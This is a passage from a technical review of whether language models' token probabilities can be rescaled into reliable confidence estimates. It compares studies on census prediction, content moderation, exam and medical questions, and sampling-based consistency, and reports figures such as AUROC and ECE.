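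Exam questions have correct answers that a model with enough knowledge could give with certainty, but two people who match on all ten facts may have different incomes. A good forecast for such a person might be 0.6, and a model that assigns 0.99 would then be overconfident even if it had learned everything there is to learn about incomes.

The table gives results for 160,000 people. AUC is the chance that a random person earning above $50,000 gets a higher score than a random person earning less. ECE compares the scores with the share of people who earned above $50,000.

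| Model | AUC, base | AUC, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Yi 34B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

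Tuning didn't lower AUC in any of the eight pairs, and it raised ECE in six. The models needed no training on census data to get these results. For comparison, a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million labelled people had an AUC of 0.79, and boosted decision trees reached 0.90.

ECE understates how much tuning changed the scores, because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Llama 3 70B's ECE rose only from 0.20 to 0.27, but the base model was underconfident by 0.07 on average and the tuned one was overconfident by 0.22. The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' scores were often close to 0 or 1. Both versions of Llama 3 70B still ranked people equally well.

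The tuned Gemma 7B is the most extreme case. It answered "above $50,000" for everyone, which was correct for the 37% of people who earn that much. These answers were useless for telling who earned more, but the probability the model assigned to "above" still ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.84, higher than the base model's. Raising the cutoff for answering "above" would make use of that ranking, and amounts to adding the intercept that temperature scaling lacks.

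Cruz and colleagues also varied how much the prompt revealed. They first gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's birthplace and race, which are weak predictors of income, and then added two facts at a time. Both the base and tuned versions were less confident when they had less information. But tuning polarised the scores even where the outcome was hard to predict. Their standard deviations were 0.16 to 0.41 in the tuned version, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 in the base model.

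Results on other census questions were less favourable. When predicting whether someone had moved house in the past year, the tuned models had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58, close to guessing. The base models did no better, at 0.50 to 0.57, so tuning can't have caused the poor results. Decision trees trained on the same facts reached 0.74, so the facts were informative.

Employment status is a harder case for the optimistic view. Tuning lowered AUC in four of the eight pairs, and for Mixtral 8x22B it fell from 0.86 to 0.60. Pessimists point to similar losses on a benchmark of scientific questions. Here, though, tuning had damaged the signal in the answer letters but not Mixtral's ability to judge who was likely to be employed. When the prompt asked the tuned model to write down a probability instead of choosing a letter, its AUC was 0.87 and its ECE only 0.06.

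### Fitted temperatures in content moderation

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether a simple correction brings overconfident scores back to a believable scale, which neither of the previous two studies did. Its content moderation benchmark combines about 1,400 items from seven existing safety datasets, split roughly equally between harmful and benign. The model answers (A) to flag a text as unsafe or (B) to let it through. Its confidence is the probability of the chosen letter, renormalised over the two.

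Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. To test the ranking, Hu also measured the error rate on the half of the items where each model was most confident, as if a human reviewer handled the rest.

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
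|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

All six models were overconfident, some severely. Five needed a temperature above 5, compared with the 2.5 that Kadavath's group used in 2022 on different tasks. The fitted temperatures cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

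The error rates are better evidence of a signal than that fall in ECE, since a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would also have a low ECE. If confidence carried no information, the more and less confident halves would contain equal numbers of errors. For Qwen2.5-32B, the less confident half, which goes to the reviewer, would contain about 84% of the errors. For OLMo-2-7B, it would contain only about 62%, even though OLMo needed the mildest temperature and had one of the lowest initial ECEs. Confidence that looks well calibrated may therefore still be poor at identifying errors.

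Most of the benefit came from differences in confidence between items in the same dataset, rather than from lower confidence on the harder datasets. When Hu ranked items within each dataset separately, the error rate on the most confident half fell from 8.4% to 7.4% for Gemma and rose from 8.4% to 9.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to leave a model this overconfident. Hu also tested four guard models, which are fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content. On datasets with no documented overlap with their training data, their ECE averaged 0.13 before any correction, compared with 0.205 for the general models.

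### Ranking outcomes and ranking answers

In the census study, Cruz and colleagues ranked people by how likely they were to earn above $50,000, whereas Plaut's group and Hu ranked answers by how likely they were to be right. A model can do well on one of these rankings and fail completely on the other.

Suppose a model scores 100 people. It gives 50 of them a 0.9 chance of having a high income, and 40 of those 50 do. It gives the other 50 a 0.1 chance, and 10 of those do. Its scores predict income with an AUROC of 0.80. But its confidence in its answer is 0.9 for every person, because a 0.1 chance of a high income is a 0.9 chance of a low one. It is right 80% of the time in both groups, and its confidence predicts which answers are wrong with an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

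Ranking people by likely outcome is the same as ranking answers by likely correctness when a model gives everyone the same answer, as the tuned Gemma 7B did. It predicted a high income for everyone and was right exactly when the person had one, so its AUC of 0.84 for income was also its AUROC for correctness. For the other models, the census AUCs support sorting people by likely outcome and choosing a better cutoff, but not sending the least confident answers for human review.

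The multiple-choice and moderation results support that use for models and questions like the ones tested. Reading a corrected score as a probability is more demanding, because it requires a good ranking and a correction fitted on labelled items of the same kind. Hu's results support reading scores this way for most of the six models, but not for Llama-3.1-8B.

### A bias that temperature cannot remove

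Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items, with an ECE of 0.03, because it correctly flagged nearly all of them. On benign items, its ECE was 0.73. Hu fitted a temperature of 9.0, which left an ECE of 0.118, and both values were the highest of the six.

Temperature scaling can't correct this bias because it never changes which answer a model gives, so it leaves the numbers of false alarms and missed harmful items unchanged. Ranking decisions by confidence helps only partly. Even when the least confident half are set aside for review, a third of the remaining decisions are wrong.

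Subtracting a constant from the log-odds of flagging would first reverse the flags with the lowest log-odds. The benefit would depend on whether harmful posts get higher log-odds than benign ones, a ranking of outcomes like the one in the census study. Hu fitted only temperatures, so we don't know how much this could help.

Much of what looked like excessive caution was a preference for the letter A or for the first option. Hu reran three of the datasets with the two letters swapped, so that (B) meant "flag". Llama's false alarms fell from 97% to 33% on XSTest, which mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with truly unsafe ones. They fell from 100% to 42% on Ethics, a set of everyday moral judgements, and from 68% to 36% on WildGuard, which includes attempts to trick models. Llama still flagged more benign items than it missed harmful ones, so some caution remained.

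OLMo-2-7B showed the opposite preference on two of the three datasets. On Ethics, it missed 80% of the harmful items with the original letters and flagged 73% of the benign ones with the letters swapped. A margin that depends this much on the labelling reflects more than the content of the post. Averaging over both orders, as in the census study, cancels some of this effect but requires a second query.

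### Log-probabilities and stated confidence

Users who can't see log-probabilities can ask a model how confident it is. Hu had each model rate its confidence from 1 to 10 and compared these ratings with the log-probabilities. For all six models, the stated confidence was better calibrated, with ECEs of 0.04 to 0.19 compared with 0.13 to 0.37 for the uncorrected log-probabilities, but the log-probabilities were better at ranking errors.

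Hu measured the ranking by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is roughly the average error rate as the system answers more items, starting with the most confident. Lower is better, and a random order would give an AURC equal to the model's overall error rate. For OLMo-2-7B, AURC was 0.246 with log-probabilities and 0.305 with stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was small: 0.096 with log-probabilities and 0.102 with stated confidence.

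A ten-point scale gives many items the same score, so it can't rank them finely. Hu also sampled each answer five times and measured how often the samples agreed. With two options, the majority can only be three, four or five out of five, which is even coarser. AURC for Qwen2.5-32B was 0.115 with sampling and 0.048 with log-probabilities.

Fitting a single temperature can correct much of the calibration error but can't improve the ranking, so log-probabilities are the better starting point when labelled examples are available. Without labels, stated confidence may be less misleading, but that depends on the task. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the reverse of Hu's calibration result on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark with ten options per question. The five small models they focused on were right 16% to 29% of the time. ECE was between 0.61 and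 0.78 for stated confidence and between 0.09 and 0.50 for token probabilities. On easier tasks, neither measure was consistently better.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also show that calibration figures from different studies are hard to compare. Some researchers use the answer letter's probability over the whole vocabulary, as Plaut's group did, while others renormalise over the valid letters, as in the census and moderation studies. The results can differ because a model that is likely to begin with some other word gives every letter a low probability, even the one it ranks highest. Switching methods changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment test with an altered output format, ECE was 0.891 with one method and 0.066 with the other.

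An independent study of medical questions supports the ranking result. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The answer letter's probability had an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.87, compared with about 0.5 to 0.7 for stated confidence. The probability did better than stated confidence for every model, and its AUROC was again higher for more accurate models.

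The useful differences in probability were close to the top of the scale. Llama 3.1-70B was correct 96% of the time when its probability was above a threshold of 99%, and 59% of the time when it was below. GPT-4o's best threshold rounded to 100%, and 98% of its answers above that threshold were correct, compared with 66% below. The signal was weaker in weaker models. On questions from mainland China's licensing exam, AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B, the smaller models in the test.

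### Short answers and older models

The multiple-choice study covers only models released before 2025 and answers that a single letter can express. The models' age weakens the evidence somewhat. Plaut and colleagues updated the study in March 2025 to cover 15 models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, and 642,210 prompts. Ranking still improved with accuracy, but calibration still did not. Most of the models gave probabilities above 0.95 even to groups of answers that were right only 60% of the time. But the newest models in that update and in the medical study were from 2024, and all six general models in Hu's 2026 paper date from 2024 or earlier.

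Hu did include GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, as a reference. Its error rate was 15.3% and its AURC was 0.093, so its log-probabilities also ranked errors better than chance. The harder problem is that OpenAI doesn't reveal token probabilities for some of its models. Plaut and colleagues therefore couldn't test the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and Hu could test only the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 mini. For many recent models, outside researchers can't check whether the signal remains.

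Decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text, provide some evidence from current systems. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models 52 descriptions of patients with joint and immune diseases or similar conditions, each with a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one. One model, Jev, was overconfident. Its diagnoses had an average probability of 0.66, but only 50% were right. Its probabilities were still informative, since 11 of the 13 diagnoses it gave at least 0.90 were right, compared with 15 of the other 39. GPT-6 Luna, which the group queried through OpenAI's interface for such decisions, was right on 21 of the 22 diagnoses it gave at least 0.90 and 12 of the other 30.

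These results show that in 2026 a model can still be overconfident on a hard task even when the answers it gives the highest probabilities are its most reliable. But the samples are small and the systems are built to output probabilities, so we can't infer from these results what fine-tuning for chat does to token probabilities.

The objection about answer length is stronger. Plaut and colleagues got similar results when they multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but their prompts asked only for a letter and a full stop. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) examines answers that a model extracts from retrieved documents. For a Llama model adapted to science and technology questions, the likelihood of the whole answer had an ECE of 0.487 and an AUROC of only 0.602. Recomputing that likelihood with token temperatures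 of 0.5, 2 and 5 gave AUROCs between 0.589 and 0.599. The scores were badly calibrated and also ranked answers poorly, so correcting their scale would have recovered little.

When a model writes out its reasoning, how well token certainty ranks its responses also depends on whether they answer the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) averages each of four measures of token certainty over complete responses. In all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, the scores separated different questions better than they separated right from wrong responses to the same question, although the difference was statistically clear in only 34. The case for a distorted but usable signal is therefore strongest when models choose short answers from a fixed list and are reasonably accurate on the task.

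## The view that the scores collapse and nothing is left to recalibrate

Rescaling works only if a model's less reliable answers have lower scores than its more reliable ones, however small the gap. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, argue that instruction tuning often destroys this ordering. They tested up to 20 open models, most released between July 2024 and August 2025, so their evidence covers newer systems than the studies by Plaut's group and Hu. They conclude that the probability of an answer letter is an unreliable measure of uncertainty in these models, and that a better measure is how often a model reaches the same answer when it works through a problem several times.

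### Overconfidence and polarisation

Müller and colleagues distinguish overconfidence from polarisation. An overconfident model's scores are too high, but they may still be lower when the model is wrong, in which case recalibration only has to correct the scale. A polarised model gives nearly every answer the same extreme score. No function of the score can separate answers that share it, so recalibration cannot distinguish a fully polarised model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

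ECE can miss this problem, just as it can favour a constant forecast. When all the scores are near 1, ECE roughly equals the model's error rate. A model that gives every answer 0.99 and is right 90% of the time therefore has an ECE of only 0.09, even though its right and wrong answers get the same score.

For this reason, Müller's group put calibration plots beside their ECE figures. The plots sort answers into bins by confidence and show the accuracy of each bin, with darker shading for bins that contain more answers.

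The same reasoning weakens one of the group's conclusions. ECE was higher on mathematics and graduate-level science than on factual questions, and the group concluded from this that token probabilities capture uncertainty about facts but not uncertainty that builds up over several steps of reasoning. But a model that assigns 0.99 to every answer would also have a higher ECE on harder questions, because it gets more of them wrong.

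### Letter probabilities in three kinds of model

OpenAI's GPT-4 report compared calibration before and after tuning. In their first experiment, Müller and colleagues extended this comparison to many more models. They tested each model on 25,316 questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K-MC (school mathematics problems with answer options) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to look up). Each prompt gave three solved examples and asked for a single letter. Reasoning models wrote out their reasoning first. Confidence was the probability of the most likely letter, renormalised over A, B, C and D.

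Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, and far more of their answers fell in the highest confidence bin than the base models' answers did. Cruz's group had found the same polarisation on census questions with two options. Mistral's tuned models were an exception.

The reasoning models split into two groups. The probabilities from OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral were as polarised as those from the tuned models, and Müller's group observed that these models settled on one option early in their reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 and two DeepSeek-R1 distillations (Llama and Qwen models trained on R1's output) compared several options before choosing. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models or better. Comparing options took much more text. In a later experiment on GPQA, Qwen3's responses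 averaged 6,827 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the larger gpt-oss model.

Because these differences followed the provider rather than the model's size or architecture, the group suspect that training methods caused them. One DeepSeek model fits this idea well, since it has the same architecture as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the pattern rests on only six reasoning models, and it isn't consistent within Mistral, whose tuned models largely escaped polarisation while its reasoning model did not. The group couldn't test the explanation because the providers haven't disclosed enough about their training.

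Magistral is also weak evidence that early commitment causes polarisation. Its reasoning almost never ended on its own, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens, removed any unfinished sentence and added one to say that the model would now give the letter it considered most correct. That added sentence may partly explain the model's high confidence. In any reasoning model, the final letter may also simply repeat a conclusion already written down, so its probability can be close to 1 even if the conclusion is wrong.

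### One prompt for all the models

The comparison between base and tuned models also depends on the prompt. Müller and colleagues tried four prompt designs and measured the total probability each kind of model put on the four letters. A low total means the model was likely to write something else.

| Kind of model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
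| Instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The main results use Prompt 1, which had the highest average. It suited the tuned models almost perfectly, but the base models put only 24% of their probability on the letters. Prompt 2, which has no instructions and ends with "The correct answer is", worked much better for the base models. Some of the spread in their scores may therefore come from the prompt format rather than uncertainty about the answer. Renormalising over the letters removes the probability of other tokens, and it clearly improved the calibration of one Mistral base model. But it can't recover a preference between letters if the format kept the model from forming one.

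The software reported only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. For Google's Gemma 3 base model, these never included any of the four answer letters, so the researchers left the model out of this experiment. The limit can also create ties. If only the chosen letter is in the top 20 and the missing letters count as zero, renormalisation gives it a confidence of exactly 1, whatever its margin over the others.

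For the final results, the group used structured decoding, which blocks every output except the permitted letters. This removed most of the invalid answers, but it also forces a model to output a letter when it would otherwise have written something else.

The pairs of models also don't isolate the effect of tuning. For example, the group compared Llama 3.1 70B with the tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which differ in version as well as tuning. They describe all their findings as observational. But polarisation appeared across several model families, and Cruz's group saw it in a different task with a different prompt, so the choice of prompt is unlikely to explain all of it.

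### Why large margins might be noise

In an appendix, Müller's group argues that temperature scaling couldn't repair the letter probabilities, though they did not test this. Their reason is that the margins between logits had become so large that the differences among the margins were "dominated by noise". Dividing the margins by a temperature would make the probabilities less extreme, but they would still reflect noise.

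Whether that is right depends on how the margins became large. Suppose the margins of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ₊ and standard deviation σ₊, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ₋ and standard deviation σ₋. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If right answers have an average margin of 12, wrong answers have an average of 10 and both standard deviations are 2, AUROC is 0.76. In a two-option test, both averages correspond to probabilities above 0.9999.

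Suppose tuning triples every margin. The averages become 36 and 30 and the standard deviations become 6, so AUROC is still 0.76, and dividing by a temperature of 3 restores the original scores exactly. Suppose instead that tuning adds 30 to every margin, plus random noise that is unrelated to correctness and has a standard deviation of 10. The averages become 42 and 40, but AUROC falls to 0.56. The margins are about equally large in both cases, so you can't tell from their size how much signal is left.

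Training could plausibly add noise like this. When a model learns to predict a given correct answer, the gradient on that answer's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. With two options, 1 − p is about 0.0003 at a margin of 8 and less than 0.000001 at a margin of 14. Training then has almost no influence on whether the margin is 8 or 14, and incidental features such as wording may determine it. This explanation may not apply to reinforcement learning, which uses different objectives.

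The results of Bentegeac's group are evidence that the appendix's argument doesn't hold in general. GPT-4o's answers to medical questions were far more accurate above a confidence threshold that rounded to 100% than below it. Margins can therefore carry a signal even when the probabilities look saturated. The margins of the newer models that Müller's group tested may still be mostly noise, but showing that would require measuring how well those margins rank answers.

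### What a calibration plot can hide

A calibration plot can't show whether the scores still separate right answers from wrong ones, because it ignores the order of scores within a bin. Suppose the top bin covers confidences from 0.9 to 1. With two answer options, every log-probability margin above about 2.2 falls into that bin. If every right answer had a margin of 14 and every wrong one had a margin of 8, all the answers would share the bin and the scores would look completely collapsed on the plot, but AUROC would be 1.

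Müller and colleagues publish AUROC values with their full plots but don't use them to judge the methods, because their subject is calibration rather than selective prediction. An earlier version of the paper suggests that this choice matters. It compares two calibration plots to show how ECE can mislead. Accuracy rises clearly with confidence in the first plot and looks unrelated to it in the second, yet the second has a lower ECE and "only a slightly lower" AUROC.

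The group use this pair as an argument against ECE, but it also shows that the shape of a plot doesn't reveal how well the scores rank answers. AUROC measures ranking directly, so the scores that look uninformative must rank answers almost as well as those that look informative. Either the second set of scores ranks answers usefully within bins, where the plot doesn't show it, or the first set ranks them poorly despite the clear slope of its plot.

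The experiment shows that these probabilities can't be taken at face value as confidence estimates. For example, a system that accepts every answer above 0.9 would accept nearly everything from a polarised model. The stronger claim, that nothing is left to recalibrate, would require AUROCs close to 0.5, or recalibrated scores that predict whether new answers are correct no better than a constant does.

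### Four methods on 685,000 long responses

In the second experiment, Müller and colleagues compared ways of scoring whole responses. They used 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models and left out base models, which coped poorly with the task. They took 250 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets and three arithmetic sets. Each model wrote ten solutions to each arithmetic question. For multiple-choice questions, it wrote ten responses for each of the four options, assessing whether that option was correct. The group applied all four scoring methods to the same 685,000 responses, so differences between methods can't come from differences in the text.

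In the multiple-choice results, the model therefore judges a single option rather than choosing among four. Since three of the four options are wrong, a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time.

Three of the methods failed. In the simplest, the model was asked to state the probability that its answer was right. Models kept giving the same few high numbers, and among the instruction-tuned models these had no relation to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. This result covers only numerical ratings. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 80 models on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro and had a separate model judge their confidence from hedging words such as "probably". These judgements had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than token probabilities or numerical ratings.

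Kadavath's group proposed P(True) in 2022. In this method, the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and the probability of (A) is the confidence score. Müller's group found that the scores bunched at one end of the scale for most models, and found no meaningful relation between the scores and correctness. The group suggests that a model has already committed to one line of reasoning by the time it judges the answer.

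A preference for one letter, like those Hu found in content moderation, could also make the scores bunch together. If a model favours (A) to about the same extent on every question, all its P(True) scores rise but may stay in the same order, and Platt scaling could correct them with an intercept. If the scores reflect only the preference, nothing can be recovered from them. Swapping the meanings of the two letters and measuring AUROC would help distinguish these cases.

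The third method, claim-conditioned probability, looks at the likely alternatives to each token. A separate model sorts them into those that fit the original meaning and those that contradict it. The token's confidence is the share of probability on the alternatives that fit, and the response's confidence is the product over all its tokens. This product shrinks towards zero as responses get longer. If every token had a confidence of 0.99, a response of 286 tokens, the average length on the easiest arithmetic set, would score 0.06. A response of 2,403 tokens, the average on GPQA, would score about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The multiplication alone could explain why the method failed, so its failure isn't evidence that the token probabilities lacked a signal.

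### The success of answer consistency

Answer consistency was the only method that worked. It scores a response by the share of the ten samples, including the response itself, that reach the same final answer. A further prompt extracts that answer from each response. This step seems dependable, because three different models agreed on 97.7% of the 10,000 responses that Müller and colleagues had them judge. Responses with higher scores were right more often on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, and the samples disagreed more on the harder sets.

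The group compared the methods by the correlation *r* between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, giving every non-empty bin equal weight. This is a poor test for polarised scores. If 9,900 of 10,000 answers fall into the top bin and the other 100 are spread over nine bins, those 100 largely determine *r*, and how the scores rank answers within the top bin doesn't affect it.

The measure also favours answer consistency on the multiple-choice sets. Suppose seven of ten responses accept an option and three reject it. The seven each get a score of 0.7 and the three each get 0.3. Only one side can be right, so if the majority is right in 70% of such cases, responses scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time and those scored 0.3 are right 30% of the time.

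Now suppose the majority is right 70% of the time whether the split is 6–4 or 10–0. The size of the majority then doesn't show which majorities to trust. But *r* is still 0.90, because scores below 0.5 belong to minority responses, which are right only 30% of the time. A high *r* can come from comparing responses to the same question, even if the scores don't help decide which questions to send to a person.

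The calibration plots are better evidence. In the invented example, unanimous judgements would score 1 but be right only 70% of the time, and a plot would show that gap. Müller's group report that accuracy stayed close to the score in their plots. This supports using answer consistency as a probability on tasks like these, and it shows that some of the polarised models' uncertainty was still visible in how their answers varied between samples.

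However, good calibration doesn't guarantee the best ranking. Del and colleagues measured AUROC for three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With a small or moderate number of samples, answer consistency separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence did. Most of the improvement came from combining the two, and two samples were enough to see it.

It is also unclear how widely the calibration result holds. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies open-ended questions and treats answers with the same meaning as one answer. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did chain-of-thought reasoning. Müller's group found good calibration in models with the same features. Their tasks may explain the difference, since each response ended in either a verdict on a given option or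 a number.

### Where answer consistency fails

Answer consistency has its most serious limit when a model repeats the same error in every sample. Suppose a physics problem gives a time in minutes, and the model fails to convert it to seconds in all ten solutions. If all ten give the same wrong number, that number gets a score of 1. Recalibration can't separate it from a right answer that also appeared ten times. More samples don't help either, because they would contain the same error.

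The method also needs a reliable way to decide which answers agree. This is easy for whole numbers but harder for quantities with units, so Müller and colleagues used a language model to group matching answers on SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. They consider this grouping difficult or even infeasible for open-ended questions.

Another obstacle is the number of tokens required. Qwen3 responses on GPQA averaged 6,827 tokens, so generating ten responses for each of four options took about 273,000 tokens per question, whereas a letter probability requires only one response.

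The scores also depend on the sampling temperature. As it approaches zero, all ten responses become nearly identical and their scores approach 1, even if the model would often have given other answers at a higher temperature. Müller's group argue that repeating the experiment at other temperatures would add little, because temperature changes the responses but not the usefulness of the methods. But answer consistency depends entirely on variation between responses, so its good calibration may not carry over to other temperatures.

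Finally, ten samples allow only ten possible scores, which creates many ties and leaves few thresholds to choose from. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* examines how this affects the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows accuracy on the remaining cases as a system rejects more of the least confident ones. Many studies join the points on this curve with straight lines, which gives a method credit for thresholds that don't exist. Replacing the lines with steps lowered the results for sampling and stated confidence by 0.7 to 4.5 points but did not change those for token log-probabilities. It also moved the top-ranked method to last place.

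## The view that token probabilities do not express belief in an answer

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that the probability of producing an answer and the probability that it is true are different quantities, and that nothing in a chat model's training should make them match. They reject the assumption, shared by optimists and pessimists about rescaling, that the two would be equal in a well-behaved model, and they regard what researchers call a calibration failure as a "category error".

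### Producing an answer and believing it

Suppose that everything a model has learned gives one answer to a question a 0.6 chance of being right and its only rival a 0.4 chance. If the model produces the first answer with probability *q* and the rival otherwise, its expected accuracy is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence gives the first a 60% chance of being correct and the second a 40% chance. If a model gives the first answer with probability *q* and the second otherwise, its expected accuracy is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* is 1, so the model should give the first answer every time, and it will be right 60% of the time. If it gave that answer only 60% of the time, it would be right 52% of the time. Across many such questions, a model that always gives the first answer has an output probability of 1 and an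 expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40, even though it hasn't misjudged the evidence.

Expected log loss, by contrast, is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.6. Wagner and Abend connect the two objectives to stages of training. Pretraining minimises log loss on text, so it teaches a model to match a distribution. Reinforcement learning scores individual responses, and the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best one. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier distribution.

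The probabilities a model should give also depend on the prompt. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that imitates text should give "are" and "is" probabilities in proportion to how often each follows in actual writing. If a user asks which word is most likely to follow, the best response is "are" every time. Wagner and Abend criticise studies that treat the difference in probabilities between the two prompts as a defect in the model.

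Imitating text doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about the world. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

Wagner and Abend propose asking the model to state a probability. The most accurate response is then the model's actual estimate, 0.6 in the example, so giving an extreme number no longer improves accuracy. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they attribute this to weaknesses in the model's knowledge or reasoning that further training could reduce.

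Their position paper has no experiments of its own. They count widespread overconfidence as evidence for their account, but other accounts also predict it, including the one Guo's group gave for image classifiers. A model that purely maximised accuracy would give every top answer a probability of 1, whether right or wrong, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Most of the chat models that Plaut's group tested scored clearly higher, so their probabilities must still reflect something besides which answer is best.

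### Probability split among wordings and among correct answers

A model can give a low probability to an answer it has strong grounds for, even if it isn't maximising accuracy. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that output probabilities are assigned to tokens, whereas a degree of belief is about a proposition. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If "Yes" gets 0.55 and other affirmative replies such as "Correct" get 0.35 between them, the sum of 0.90 is a more plausible reading of the model's degree of belief than 0.55.

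Adding up the probabilities of equivalent replies is harder when the replies are hedged. Wagner and Abend ask how much of the probability of "probably heads" should count towards "heads". More fundamentally, *Are language models rational?* (2024) ties the strength of a belief to how hard it is to give up in the face of new evidence, which a next-token probability doesn't directly measure.

Spread over wordings can even be high when doubt about correctness is low, or low when doubt is high. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small Qwen model. On an opinion question, the model's probability was spread over many phrasings, but the sampled answers all took the same position. On a mathematics question, the sampled answers agreed with one another and were wrong. The survey therefore separates uncertainty, meaning how spread out a model's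 predictions are, from confidence, meaning its belief that an answer is correct, and only confidence can be checked against the truth.

Grouping equivalent wordings doesn't help when several different answers are correct. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 to name one president. "Barack" was the most likely first name, but its probability was only 0.377 because other names, such as Abraham Lincoln's, would also have been correct. When they asked about the future of the universe, which physicists haven't settled, the top probability was very high. They attribute this to the model having learned many presidents' names but only one hypothesis about the universe. Anyone who read these probabilities as confidence would trust the answer about the universe more than the correct answer about the president.

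### Reading evidence from the logits

Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to the softmax, which keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues compare a model trained on a question three times, with a different answer each time, to one trained on it 3,000 times, with the same three answers in equal shares. Both would give each answer a probability of one third, but the second has far more evidence that all three are acceptable.

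Their method, LogTokU, treats the K largest logits at each position, α₁ to α<sub>K</sub>, as amounts of evidence. It measures the lack of evidence as

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

With K = 2, this is 0.05 for logits of 20 and 18, and 0.033 for 30 and 28. Another quantity measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the candidates. The method multiplies the two, so a token counts as unreliable when its evidence is both weak and evenly spread. The name of a president should have strong but evenly spread evidence, which Ma and colleagues interpret as knowing more than one answer. They score a whole response by averaging over its least reliable tokens.

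On TruthfulQA, with six Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the new score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for token probability and 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy, which measures how spread out the token probabilities are. It was the best of the scores tested for every model. However, the correctness labels are approximate, because an answer counted as correct if its automatically measured similarity to a reference answer was high enough.

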